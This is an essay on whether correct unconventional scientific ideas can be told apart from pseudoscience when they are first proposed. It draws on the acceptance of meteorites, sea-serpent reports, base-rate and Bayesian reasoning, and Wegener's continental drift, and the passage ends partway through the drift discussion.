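# Why correct unconventional ideas are hard to tell from pseudoscience when they are first proposed

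## What the problem is and the words used for it

Scientists regularly meet claims that conflict with what nearly everyone in their field believes. Most are wrong, but a few turn out to be right, and some of those were ridiculed at first. Philosophers and historians of science have long asked whether anyone can tell the two kinds apart before the decisive evidence arrives. Meteorites are a standard case, partly because opinion changed so fast. In 1794 most learned Europeans regarded stones falling from the sky as a peasant superstition, but by the end of 1803 hardly any did.

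### Stones from the sky

*Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research* (Marvin, 2007) details the reasons people doubted that stones fell from the sky. People had believed in falling stones since antiquity, but they had also believed in rains of blood, milk and wool. By the mid-eighteenth century, naturalists had recognised the many "thunderstones" in collections as fossils, lumps of pyrite and prehistoric axe heads, so they had no specimen that must have fallen from the sky. They also had no physical explanation for where such stones could come from. Most scholars had given up the old idea that solid bodies condense in the air, and both Aristotle and Newton had held that no small bodies exist in space beyond the Moon. The only remaining evidence was testimony, much of it from farm workers, about events that nobody could repeat.

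Skeptics also argued from the lack of good evidence. John Pringle, later president of the Royal Society in London, wrote in 1759 that he had read every account of fiery meteors he could find and met no well-attested case of one reaching the ground. If they had really fallen, he thought, strong evidence would have turned up long before. The sociologist Ron Westrum, in *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies* (1978), studied how such reports reached scientists, or failed to. Westrum calls Pringle's presumption reasonable but shows that it wrongly assumes witnesses report what they see. Domenico Tata, a professor in Naples, had examined a stone that five shepherds said they saw fall in Calabria in 1755. He published nothing about it for almost forty years, because friends warned him that savants would laugh. (The stone is lost, and specialists now consider the fall doubtful.) Disbelief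 therefore kept reports out of print, which made it seem better founded than it was.

Specimens did not settle whether stones fell from the sky. In September 1768, harvesters at Lucé, in north-western France, reported that a stone had dropped into a field and was too hot to pick up. The Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris gave a piece to three chemists, including Antoine Lavoisier. They measured 55.5 per cent "vitrifiable earth", 36 per cent iron and 8.5 per cent sulphur, and concluded that lightning had struck an ordinary pyrite-rich sandstone. A second stone, from Normandy, looked much the same, so they inferred that lightning was more likely to strike rocks containing pyrite.

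Ernst Chladni was an outsider to the question, trained in law and known for his work on the physics of sound. After a conversation in 1793 with the Göttingen physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, he spent three weeks in the library there collecting old reports of fireballs and falling masses. The descriptions matched so closely across countries and centuries that he judged the witnesses to be telling the truth. His book of April 1794 claimed that masses of stone and iron fall from the sky, form fireballs as they plunge through the atmosphere, and come from space. German reviewers disliked it. One complained that Chladni had assumed materials whose existence nobody had proved and then added forces and motions as the hypothesis required. The complaint had some merit on the evidence available that spring, because Chladni had never seen a fall and was relying on other people's accounts.

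Then stones fell in front of better-placed witnesses. On 16 June 1794 hundreds fell near Siena, a university city, and afterwards no one in Italy disputed that they had fallen. In December 1795 a 56-pound stone hit the ground about thirty feet from a labourer at Wold Cottage in Yorkshire. In 1798 a shower of stones fell near Benares, in India. Joseph Banks, president of the Royal Society, noticed that the description of the Benares stones matched his samples from Siena and Yorkshire, and he asked the chemist Edward Howard to analyse them.

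Howard worked with the mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon, who separated the components of the stones under a magnifying glass so that Howard could test each one. The metal grains in all four stones contained nickel, as did the lumps of "native iron" that travellers had found in Siberia and Argentina, far from any volcano. No known rock of the Earth's crust had this make-up. Howard published in 1802 and persuaded leading chemists in England, France and Germany. On 26 April 1803 nearly 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went there, questioned people along the way and mapped where the stones lay. He established that nobody in the district had owned such stones before the explosion and that no local mine or foundry held anything like them. His report that July ended the remaining resistance.

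It ended resistance to only one claim, that stones fall from the sky. Many scientists kept attributing the stones to lunar volcanoes or to condensation in the atmosphere until about 1860, and measured orbits first showed in the 1950s that meteorites come from within the solar system. The statement "Chladni was right" therefore needs qualifying, because he was shown to be right about the falls within a decade but about an origin in space only much later.

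### Sea serpents, and the exact problem

Testimony of the same kind supported the existence of sea serpents, and some of it came from naval officers, who were at least as respectable as the harvesters of Lucé. In August 1817 people around Gloucester, Massachusetts, reported an enormous snake-like animal in the harbour, and the Linnaean Society of New England appointed three men to collect evidence. In August 1848 the captain and several of the crew of the British warship *Daedalus* watched what they took to be a serpent at least sixty feet long, some 300 miles off southern Africa.

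The anatomist Richard Owen answered them in a letter to *The Times* (1848). He thought they had probably seen a large seal. His main argument was that if giant serpents existed, generations of them must have died, each leaving some 200 vertebrae, yet no museum in Europe had a snake vertebra larger than those of ordinary pythons and boas. He added that one could collect more eyewitnesses for ghosts than for sea serpents.

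Owen's argument is the same as Pringle's, that if the thing were real, we would have the evidence by now. Pringle was wrong, but Owen, as far as anyone can tell, was right. Westrum wrote in 1978 that there was still no carcass to examine. Owen's version was also stronger, because bones wash ashore whether or not witnesses fear ridicule, and Scandinavian museums had many whale and walrus skeletons from the same coasts. But a defender of Pringle could have said something similar about stones, which were in fact already in cabinets, described as something else.

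Physical remains did not clearly favour the stones at first either. In 1808, fishermen in Orkney gave sworn testimony about a sea serpent whose vertebrae survived, and Owen identified the vertebrae as a shark's. According to Marvin, chemists had analysed three of the supposedly fallen objects before Howard began, and none concluded that the object had fallen. The case for falling stones in 1800 therefore looked much like the case for sea serpents in 1848. Both rested on a lot of sincere testimony and some specimens that experts had explained as something ordinary.

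An *unconventional proposal* is a claim that, whatever its merits, conflicts with what most specialists in the field believe when it is proposed. The problem is how well anyone can tell correct unconventional proposals from baseless ones using only the evidence available at that time.

The restriction to evidence available at the time matters a good deal. Westrum writes that the evidence of 1772 and that of 1801 differed only in quantity. That is accurate about the stones but less fair to the chemists, because Howard measured nickel by a method that a Berlin chemist had described only in 1797. (Howard thought that earlier analysts would have found the nickel if they had tested the metal separately.) But the Paris chemists already knew that stones from distant places resembled each other, and they explained the resemblance away. So part of their mistake was unavoidable in 1769, but they could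 arguably have avoided the rest.

### Pseudoscience, cranks and the fringe

*Pseudoscience* is doctrine that is presented as science but lacks the reliability people expect of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) discusses a definition under which a claim is pseudoscientific if it is not scientific and belongs to a doctrine whose leading advocates present it as the most trustworthy account of its subject. The word "doctrine" excludes mere incompetence. A biochemist who runs sloppy experiments on all sorts of topics is a bad scientist, but the work becomes pseudoscience if the experiments are always in support of the same rejected theory about a muscle protein.

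This definition doesn't require the doctrine to be false. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Lugg, who holds that a clairvoyant's predictions are pseudoscientific whether or not they are correct. Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the best-known test of a scientific theory, acknowledged when he posed the problem that "pseudo-science may happen to stumble on the truth".

*Demarcation* is the attempt to state what separates science from pseudoscience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders how to tell a doctor from a quack and decides that only someone who knows medicine can. This doesn't much help someone who doesn't yet know medicine and has to choose a teacher.

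A *crank* is a person who holds to an unconventional claim and does not respond to criticism. The Stanford entry contrasts a palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's with a typical creationist who thinks humans lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus*. The palaeontologist will listen to colleagues and probably give way if their arguments are strong enough, while the creationist avoids the arguments that matter. Both are wrong about fossils, but only the creationist's conduct fits this definition.

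A *fringe theory* is one that most specialists do not take seriously at a given date. Writers often use "fringe" to mean "obviously false". The philosopher Laura Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, tries to strip that out and offers three measures of how fringe a theory is:

- The sociological measure is the theory's degree of absence from the places where the discipline argues, chiefly its peer-reviewed journals.
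- The cognitive measure is whether the theory puts anomalies in the foreground or reinterprets known data through unusual concepts.
- The normative measure is the number of accepted norms the theory defies. Gradowski lists seven: evidence that specialists accept, consistency with established theory, an understood or at least possible mechanism, internal coherence, parsimony, controlled experiment, and a proposer with the relevant training.

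Chladni in 1794 scores high on all of them. According to Marvin, no article in German seriously discussed his ideas until 1796. He built his case on anomalies such as the Siberian iron. He relied on a kind of evidence his colleagues rejected, contradicted Newton on what space contains, and had done no experiments on the subject. He did offer a mechanism, frictional heating in the air.

Gradowski's account is neutral in that a high score does not by itself make a theory false or undeserving of the tolerance she argues for. But it is not entirely neutral, because incoherence and a lack of acceptable evidence are reasons to doubt a theory as well as reasons why specialists ignore it. The score therefore probably carries some information about truth, though how much is an empirical question.

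The measures describe a theory's standing among specialists, which changes over time, so calling a theory "fringe" means little without a date. Continental drift was fringe for the first half of the twentieth century and mainstream after 1967. The idea that stones fall from the sky lost acceptance and later regained it. A leading naturalist printed pictures of such stones in 1565, scholars in 1770 considered them a popular misconception, and by 1804 they were a research topic.

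### Three questions that get run together

People who cite Chladni in defense of a rejected idea tend to merge three questions: whether the claim is true, whether it was reasonable to believe it at the time, and whether its proponents behaved scientifically. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

Someone in the sixteenth century who believed that stones fall from the sky because he owned a fossil that had supposedly done so would have been right, but his evidence was irrelevant. Pringle was wrong but had decent grounds for his view. The French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. He then used equally respectable reasoning to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, which he named Vulcan, but that planet does not exist.

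How people behave in a dispute also doesn't show whether they are right, or even whether their view is the orthodox one. Guillaume-Antoine DeLuc of Geneva defended what had been the majority view. He heard Howard present his results in London, then published a rebuttal without mentioning them. He had already explained the Siberian iron as volcanic, then as the product of a forgotten smelting works, and had called the question perfectly settled. The mineralogist Eugène Patrin attacked Howard just as fiercely, but conceded every point in print after de Bournon replied.

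Informed people disagreed about whether it was reasonable to believe Chladni in 1794. The Göttingen naturalist Johann Blumenbach was convinced within months. Taking the idea seriously was surely reasonable, since so many independent accounts agreed on odd details. Full belief is harder to defend before the Siena fall. Once Howard published his analyses, it became hard to defend rejecting the idea outright.

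### Two ways to be wrong

A community judging an unconventional proposal can err by dismissing a correct idea, as the Paris chemists did, or by accepting a wrong one, as the Boston naturalists did. According to American Heritage's *When New England Saw Serpent*, a farmer on Cape Ann killed a humped snake three and a half feet long, and the Linnaean Society dissected it, declared it the sea serpent's offspring and named it *Scoliophis atlanticus*. A French naturalist then pointed out that it was a common black snake with a disease.

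| | Experts dismissed it | Experts embraced it |
|---|---|---|
| **The idea was correct** | Error: Paris chemists deny that the Lucé stone fell (1769) | Howard and other chemists accept that stones fall (1802) |
| **The idea was wrong** | A royal commission tests Franz Mesmer's "animal magnetism", a supposed healing force, and finds no evidence for it (1784) | Error: Boston naturalists name a new sea serpent (1817) |

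Lavoisier appears twice in the left-hand column. He signed the Lucé report, and he largely designed the 1784 trials of animal magnetism, in which neither subjects nor investigators knew who was getting the real treatment. He brought much the same scepticism to both cases, but he was wrong about the falling stone and right about animal magnetism. It probably helped that he could test animal magnetism in a trial, whereas he could not arrange to see a stone fall from the sky.

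People who guard against accepting false reports become more likely to reject true ones. A rule of ignoring lay testimony about marvels would have prevented the Bostonians' mistake about the snake. But an editor in Montpellier followed roughly the same rule after stones fell at Barbotan in 1790. A mayor certified that at least 300 citizens had seen them fall, and the editor called the event physically impossible. Some thinkers accept the risk of dismissing true reports. Westrum cites Michael Polanyi's argument that scientists may do better to ignore anomalous data, even from other scientists, than to spend their time refuting it, and agrees that distrust of strange reports usually serves science well.

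During the *Daedalus* affair, The Spectator's *Evidence of the Great Sea Serpent* (1848) called absolute incredulity as great a mark of ignorance as absolute credulity. This is reasonable advice about temperament, but as a policy it doesn't account for how often each attitude would lead to a mistake, which depends on what share of unconventional proposals are true.

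## How rarely unconventional proposals are right

The *base rate* of a kind of proposal is the share of those proposals that turn out to be correct. If the base rate is low enough, most proposals that pass even a fairly good test will still be wrong.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers receive 1,000 unconventional proposals, of which 5 are correct, and use a check that passes 80 per cent of correct proposals and 5 per cent of wrong ones. The check would pass 4 of the 5 correct proposals and about 50 of the 995 wrong ones. Only 4 of the roughly 54 proposals that pass, or about 7 per cent, would be correct.

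*Bayes' rule*, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, gives the same answer in a form that makes it easy to add more evidence. It starts from the odds before the check, which here are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. It multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A correct proposal is 80/5 = 16 times more likely to pass than a wrong one, so:

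odds after the check = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/199 × 16 = 16/199

Odds of 16 to 199 are a probability of 16/215, or about 7 per cent.

If a proposal then passes a second, independent check of the same quality, its odds of being correct rise by another factor of 16, to 256:199, a probability of about 56 per cent. A third pass would raise that to about 95 per cent. But each check also rejects a fifth of the correct proposals that reach it, so on average only about half of the original five would survive all three.

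A 7 per cent chance is low, but it is about fifteen times the proposal's chance before the first check. A reviewer is wrong to say the check showed nothing just because the proposal is still probably wrong. If naturalists throw out every report of a falling stone because no single report is convincing, the evidence never accumulates.

### Checks that share a cause

The second factor of 16 is valid only if the checks are independent. Among wrong proposals, those that passed the first check must be no more likely than the rest to pass the second, and the same must be true among correct proposals.

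John Earman shows in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) that enough independent witnesses can make an event credible, however improbable it was to begin with, as long as its probability was not zero. Each witness need only be somewhat more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't, so the witnesses needn't be individually reliable. This helps to explain why Chladni's collection of fireball reports was stronger evidence than any single report in it. Accounts from so many places and times were less likely to share a source of error, though old stories do get copied.

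Experts in one field often share a source of error. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1847 Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Gabriel Lamé, two of the best mathematicians in France, each believed he had proved it. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*, both had relied on the same tacit assumption about complex numbers. They assumed that a number can be broken down into primes in only one way, which is false in some systems of complex numbers. If Lamé had refereed Cauchy's proof, he might well have passed it. Another Nautilus article reports that many amateurs still make this assumption in their own proofs.

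In the worked example, suppose that half of the 50 wrong proposals that passed the first check passed because of an error that every reviewer in the field makes. The second check then passes all 25 of those, about one of the other 25, and about 3 correct proposals. A proposal that passes both checks therefore has roughly an 11 per cent chance of being correct, instead of 56 per cent.

### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

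The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the sentence "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979), but the idea is much older. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that the more unusual a reported event is, the weaker the testimony for it becomes. Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) traces similar wording through two centuries of religious and paranormal disputes. An 1824 attack on the Quakers included a demand for "extraordinary proofs" from their prophetesses. A 1911 book defending photographs of spirits contains almost the same sentence as Sagan's, but its author thought he had the evidence.

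The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out when the maxim holds. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he imagines a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. Somebody draws a ball from an urn holding 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness announces that the ball is white. The probability that it is white is only 9/1008, or less than 1 per cent, because the likelihood ratio is 9 and the odds against drawing a white ball were 999 to 1.

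Suppose instead that the urn holds the numbers 1 to 1,000 and the same witness announces number 79. Drawing 79 was as improbable beforehand as drawing the white ball, but the probability that it came out is 9/10 given the report. A witness who lies about a black ball can only say "white", whereas one who lies about a number has 999 wrong numbers to choose from and would rarely pick 79. The likelihood ratio is therefore almost 9,000. The ratio drops if the witness has a reason to say 79. For example, if a bet on that number leads the witness to name it in one lie out of nine, the probability that it came out falls to 7.5 per cent.

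An improbable claim doesn't always need unusual evidence, which is why people can reasonably believe the lottery results in a newspaper. Earman uses reports of lottery numbers and of coloured balls against both sides of an eighteenth-century argument. Hume's principle that testimony weakens as events get stranger fails for the lottery numbers. The philosopher Richard Price had replied that improbability as such never weakens honest testimony, but an honest witness can still misperceive a ball's colour.

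On this reading, the maxim sets a minimum likelihood ratio. A proposal that starts at odds of 1 to 199 needs evidence with a ratio above 199 to become more likely true than false. A check that passes 80 per cent of correct proposals and 5 per cent of wrong ones has a ratio of 16. Passing every correct proposal would raise the ratio only to 20, while cutting the share of wrong proposals that pass to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 160. Extraordinary evidence is therefore evidence that would rarely appear if the claim were false, and ordinary methods can produce it. Howard's nickel result came from ordinary chemical analysis, but it would have been a strange coincidence if the four stones were local rocks struck by lightning.

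The demand for evidence is stricter than it looks when there are many proposals. Up to one time in a hundred, chance alone can produce evidence that favours a wrong claim by 100 to 1. Among 995 wrong proposals, this could happen about ten times, which is twice the number of correct proposals.

The usual objection to Sagan's maxim is that nobody defines "extraordinary." David Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, points out that Sagan never did, and that critics have used the maxim against ordinary scientific hypotheses. For example, in 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid hit North America 12,900 years ago and set off a cold period, after finding glass and carbon spherules and raised levels of iridium in sediments of that date. Two critics replied the next year that this was an extraordinary claim and needed extraordinary evidence.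 Deming thinks such uses suppress new ideas. He would call a claim extraordinary only if a massive number of observations directly contradict it, as with the claim that a piece of lead hung in the air, and not merely because it is new or most experts reject it.

Deming is right that the maxim means little unless the person using it says how improbable the claim is and why. His own definition of "extraordinary" is harder to accept. He attributes it to Hume, but in the passages Skepticblog quotes, Hume calls the freezing of water "extraordinary" for someone who has only lived in a hot country, while denying that it contradicts that person's experience. Deming's definition is closer to what Hume meant by a miracle. It is also too permissive. If an experimenter changes one parameter of a cold fusion apparatus and reports heat, Deming would disregard the earlier failures and count one result in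 favour and none against. But earlier failures with similar equipment are surely evidence about the next attempt. How strong that evidence is depends on which past cases are similar enough to count.

### Which proposals to count

Any proposal belongs to many classes with different base rates. This is the *reference class problem*. Chladni's 1794 book was a claim by someone with no training in the subject, a claim by a respected physicist, and a defence of peasant testimony about marvels falling from the sky. The last class also included reports of rains of blood and milk. Earman raises the same difficulty about witnesses to miracles. Religious enthusiasts may often be deceived, but witnesses determined to keep false miracles out of the record may seldom be. A narrower class fits the case better but has fewer past examples, and the narrowest contains only the proposal itself, so it has no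 track record.

The choice can matter more than the quality of the check. The table uses the same check as before with different hypothetical base rates.

| Base rate | Chance of being correct after one pass | After two independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 7% | 56% |
| 5 in 100 | 46% | 93% |
| 20 in 100 | 80% | 98% |

Amateur mathematics comes closest to providing a real count of how often unconventional proposals are right, because the question is fixed and experts can check the answer. In 1908 the Göttingen academy announced a 100,000-mark prize, bequeathed by Paul Wolfskehl, for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Simon Singh's *The Whole Story* reports that 621 proofs arrived in the first year, most of them from amateurs, and that all were flawed. According to MacTutor's *27th June*, the total eventually reached the thousands. Andrew Wiles, who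 collected the prize in 1997, was a Princeton professor who had specialised in the relevant mathematics since graduate school.

At 95 per cent confidence, no successes in 621 attempts is compatible with any base rate from zero to about 5 in 1,000, which is also the figure in the worked example. These entries are also an imperfect stand-in for unconventional proposals. Mathematicians generally expected the theorem to be true, so they had reason to doubt only that a newcomer had proved it. And a prize of that size probably attracted people who would otherwise never have tried.

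The evidence is much looser for letters to physicists and science writers. Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy* describes decades of unsolicited theories of everything. The columnist admits to deleting them because checking the reasoning would take time and expertise that a journalist doesn't have, but someone who deletes letters unread can't say what share of them was right. The column also reports that the science writer Margaret Wertheim attended a meeting of outsider physicists and compared it to watching thirty Jesus Christs, because every speaker claimed to have the one true answer. If thirty complete theories of physics contradict one another, at most one can be correct, which caps the base rate at about 3 per cent.

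Specialists' record is mixed too. Cauchy and Lamé failed in their attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Ferdinand Lindemann, who proved in 1882 that π is transcendental, published four mistaken proofs of the theorem between 1901 and 1909. Wiles's first version, announced in June 1993, had a serious gap, which he and his former student Richard Taylor repaired in September 1994. These cases don't show how often experts make such errors, because they don't come from a count of specialists' attempts like the one the prize's administrators made of entries.

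### Paul Graham's exception for experts

In *Crazy New Ideas*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2021) agrees that most implausible ideas are bad, but argues that those proposed by reasonable people with deep expertise should be treated differently. Such experts know how implausible their ideas sound, so their willingness to propose them suggests that they know something the listener doesn't. Graham adds that experts are too attached to current ideas, so they filter their own strange thoughts too strictly before speaking publicly. He concludes that someone who bet on every implausible idea from a reasonable expert would come out ahead, though he limits this mainly to mathematics, engineering and the hard sciences.

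In terms of Bayes' rule, Graham treats an expert's willingness to propose an implausible idea as evidence for it. That evidence is weaker the more often reasonable experts propose implausible ideas that are wrong. He doesn't count how often this happens, and the examples that come to mind are mixed. The astronomer Fred Hoyle was right that stars forge chemical elements, but he also said that flu viruses come from outer space. The chemist Linus Pauling spent his last decades promoting huge doses of vitamin C for illnesses from colds to cancer, despite strong counter-evidence.

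Flu and cancer were outside the fields Hoyle and Pauling were known for, but it is hard to defend Graham on that basis, because he says in a note that the expertise may be in another field and that such crossovers are especially promising. This lets him count Chladni, an expert on sound, and Alfred Wegener, the meteorologist who proposed continental drift. But it means that Pauling counts too, and it weakens the original argument, because an expert from another field may not know how implausible the idea sounds or why.

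Gradowski found that nearly all the successful fringe theories she studied came from outsiders to the field or people without an institution. This doesn't refute Graham's claim, which is about how often experts' proposals succeed, because Gradowski started from successes and looked at who proposed them. If outsiders make 9,900 proposals, of which 1 in 1,000 is correct, and specialists make 100, of which 1 in 20 is correct, outsiders will have about ten successes and specialists five, even though each specialist's proposal was fifty times as likely to be right. Gradowski's sample also leans towards outsiders because she counts lack of relevant training as one of the things that make a theory fringe.

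Graham's argument is therefore still a reason to use a higher base rate for experts in their own field, though nobody knows how much higher. It doesn't show that their implausible ideas are usually right, and he doesn't claim that they are. He reckons an idea with a 10 per cent chance of success is worth working on if it would make things more than ten times better. Someone who worked only on such ideas would still expect nine in ten to fail. The argument also depends on recognising a "reasonable" person, which is hard because the usual checklists of crank behaviour have flaws.

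### Ideas that fail because nobody works on them

All these estimates count a proposal as wrong if it never won acceptance. Gradowski objects that little follows from the failure of fringe theories, because scientists' hostility keeps people from developing them. Few publications on continental drift appeared between 1930 and 1960, and *Nature* printed none before 1960. Mariners reported glowing "milky seas" 235 times between 1915 and 1993, but researchers did not confirm a sighting until 2005, using old satellite images. A list of failed ideas compiled in 1950 would have included continental drift, and probably milky seas too.

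The objection is sound, and the worked example gives an idea of how much it matters. Suppose the 5 correct proposals are only the ones that somebody took up, and another 5 were correct but neglected. The true base rate is then 1 per cent, and a proposal that passes one check has a 14 per cent chance of being correct instead of 7. If nine correct ideas were neglected for every one taken up, the base rate would be 5 per cent and the chance after one pass about 46 per cent, so a proposal that passes should be taken much more seriously. But for half of all the proposals to be correct, 495 of the 500 correct ones would have to have been neglected.

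Some failures also have little to do with neglect. Experts found faults in the 621 Fermat proofs, and the thirty theories of physics contradict one another, which more funding would not change. Gradowski adds that most mainstream theories have eventually failed too. That is a fair reason for specialists to be humble, but it is weaker support for any particular rival, since the orthodox theory and the rival can both be wrong.

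Her own account of magnetic sensing in birds shows that a correct idea can also go unrecognized because the tests of it are poor. A naturalist proposed in 1859 that birds navigate by the Earth's magnetic field, and a leading biologist called the idea absurd. Researchers tested it several times between the 1920s and the 1960s, but their methods were poor (one was to give a carrier pigeon a magnet) and they found nothing. In 1966 Wolfgang Wiltschko and Friedrich Merkel used coils to shift the direction of magnetic north around caged robins, and the birds changed direction to match. A failed test counts against an idea only to the extent that the test would have succeeded if the idea were true. By the same reasoning, neglect is a weak explanation for the lack of evidence for the Loch Ness monster, because people have been trying to photograph it for decades and should have a clear picture by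 now if a large animal lived in the lake.

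## Correct ideas that arrived incomplete and partly wrong

An idea can also fail a test because of something its proposer attached to it. A central claim, such as that the continents have moved, usually comes with a proposed cause, some measurements, and assumptions about instruments and neighbouring sciences. Critics who prove that the cause is impossible and that one of the measurements is bad may believe they have refuted the central claim too.

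### The Duhem problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists cannot derive a prediction from a hypothesis alone. They also need auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instrument works and that no unknown force is interfering. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but scientists cannot tell which by logic alone. Philosophers call this the *Duhem problem*.

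When the orbits of Uranus and Mercury didn't match predictions, Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravity both times and proposed that an unknown planet was responsible. He was right about Uranus, but for Mercury the law itself needed replacing, and Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the orbit in 1915. Le Verrier had no good way of knowing beforehand that the two cases were different.

Holding on to a claim after a failed test is therefore not always stubbornness. Unfortunately, the same move is open to anyone. A believer in sea serpents can answer Owen's point about the missing vertebrae by assuming that the bones sink. (Imre Lakatos's account of research programmes was partly an attempt to say when such rescues are legitimate.)

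Probability gives some guidance on how much refuting one part of a claim should lower confidence in the rest. Suppose a geologist gives a 20 per cent chance that continents have moved, and a 40 per cent chance that, if they have, tidal forces moved them. A physicist then proves that tides are far too weak. Out of every 100 chances, the geologist had assigned 8 to movement by tides, 12 to movement by something else and 80 to no movement. Removing the 8 leaves 12 out of 92, or 13 per cent. If the geologist had instead given tides a 95 per cent chance of being the cause of any movement, the proof would leave 1 out of 81, or about 1 per cent. The size of the drop depends on how likely it is that there is another cause nobody has worked out yet.

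### What Wegener proposed

Geologists badly needed a new theory by the time Alfred Wegener offered one. In the nineteenth century, most believed that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, and that mountains were wrinkles in its surface, like those on a drying apple. In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes describes three findings that discredited this theory. Geologists mapping the Alps and the Appalachians found that folding had shortened the rock layers by hundreds of miles, far more than cooling could explain. Surveyors measuring gravity found that mountains float on denser material below, which is called *isostasy*. And physicists discovered that radioactive elements heat the Earth from within, so geologists no longer had reason to assume that it was steadily cooling.

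Isostasy also made it harder to explain the strikingly similar fossil plants and animals that palaeontologists had found in India, Africa and South America. The fossils were evidence that these lands had once been connected. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess had attributed them to a giant southern continent, parts of which later collapsed to become ocean floor. But if continents float because they are lighter than the ocean floor, they can't sink into it.

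Wegener's answer, which he published in 1912 and expanded into a book in 1915, was that the continents had moved sideways. He had four main kinds of evidence:

- **Coastlines.** The edges of South America and Africa fit together, especially at the rim of the submerged continental shelf.
- **Fossils.** Some species lived on both sides of oceans they could not have crossed. The small reptile *Mesosaurus*, for example, is known only from southern Africa and South America.
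- **Rocks.** Old belts of folded rock stop at one shore of the Atlantic and resume at the other.
- **Ancient climates.** Glaciers left their marks some 300 million years ago in places that are now hot, including India, and there are remains of warm-climate life in places that are now cold.

Wegener compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper. If the edges fit and the lines of print continue across them, the pieces almost certainly belong together.

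### The parts that were wrong

The weakest part of Wegener's theory was his explanation of what moved the continents. He suggested that tides and forces from the Earth's rotation pushed them along. According to the Linda Hall Library, the Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys gave drift one paragraph in an appendix to his 1924 textbook and called it "impossible", because a small force cannot push a continent across a sea floor that resists it. The British geologist Arthur Holmes favoured drift, but in *Radioactivity and Earth movements* he accepted this part of the criticism. He reported that the tidal force would have to be 10 billion times stronger to move continents as Wegener proposed, and that such a force would stop the Earth rotating in about a year.

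Another difficulty in Wegener's account was that the sea floor had to be weak enough for continents to push through it, yet strong enough to crumple their leading edges into mountains.

Explorers determined the longitude of Sabine Island, off Greenland's east coast, in 1823, 1870 and 1906. The Manchester Guardian's *Wegener Theory* (1934) reports that Wegener inferred from these positions that Greenland was drifting west by about thirty metres a year. The director of the Danish Geodetic Survey gave Wegener's figure as twenty metres. The survey measured the longitude of a single pillar in west Greenland in 1927 and 1936. According to *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* (1939), the two results were practically the same, and the director attributed the earlier shifts to observational error.

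The Danish result showed that Wegener's estimate of Greenland's speed was wrong, but it gave almost no evidence about whether Greenland moves at all. At twenty metres a year, the pillar would have shifted 180 metres between the two visits. Plates move at 3 to 10 centimetres a year, so the real shift was less than a metre, too small for the instruments of the time to detect.

Wegener overestimated the speed of drift, and he also dated it too recently. O'Hara (2018) points out that his maps keep the North Atlantic nearly closed until about two million years ago, which makes that ocean much too young. Some of his evidence seemed to support the late date. Fano and Macchia note in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that he also matched the ridges of debris that ice sheets had left in Europe and North America. Those ridges date from the recent ice ages,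 when the Atlantic was already thousands of kilometres wide, so the match was a coincidence.

| Part of the proposal | Wegener's version | Present view |
|---|---|---|
| Central claim | The continents were once together and have moved apart | Correct |
| What moves | Continents, through the ocean floor | Plates that carry continents and ocean floor together |
| Cause | Tides and the Earth's rotation | Heat-driven circulation inside the Earth |
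| Speed | Greenland moves 20 to 30 metres a year | 3 to 10 centimetres a year |
| North Atlantic | Nearly closed until about 2 million years ago | Much older |

### New York, 1926, and after

Many historians think American opinion on continental drift turned at a symposium that the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held in New York in November 1926. Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, disagrees. Americans had already discussed drift at length, and he considers the meeting unimportant compared with a 1928 volume that purported to contain its papers. He also does not think the papers were good enough to justify rejecting every form of continental movement.

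Some critics objected mainly to Wegener's method. The British geologist Philip Lake wrote in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause" (reprinted in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*). The palaeontologist Edward Berry complained in the 1928 volume that Wegener had started with an idea and then searched the literature selectively for support. The charge was fair in places, such as on the ice-age ridges, but it did not explain the southern fossils.

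In 1932 the Americans Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis offered a rival explanation of the fossils, proposing that narrow strips of land like the isthmus of Panama had occasionally risen to connect the continents and later sunk. Oreskes calls this "patently ad hoc", because the only evidence for the strips was the fossils they were meant to explain. Wegener had already objected to land bridges in general, arguing that light continental rock would not sink into the ocean floor. Many geologists accepted the isthmuses anyway, which made the fossil evidence for drift much less persuasive in North America.

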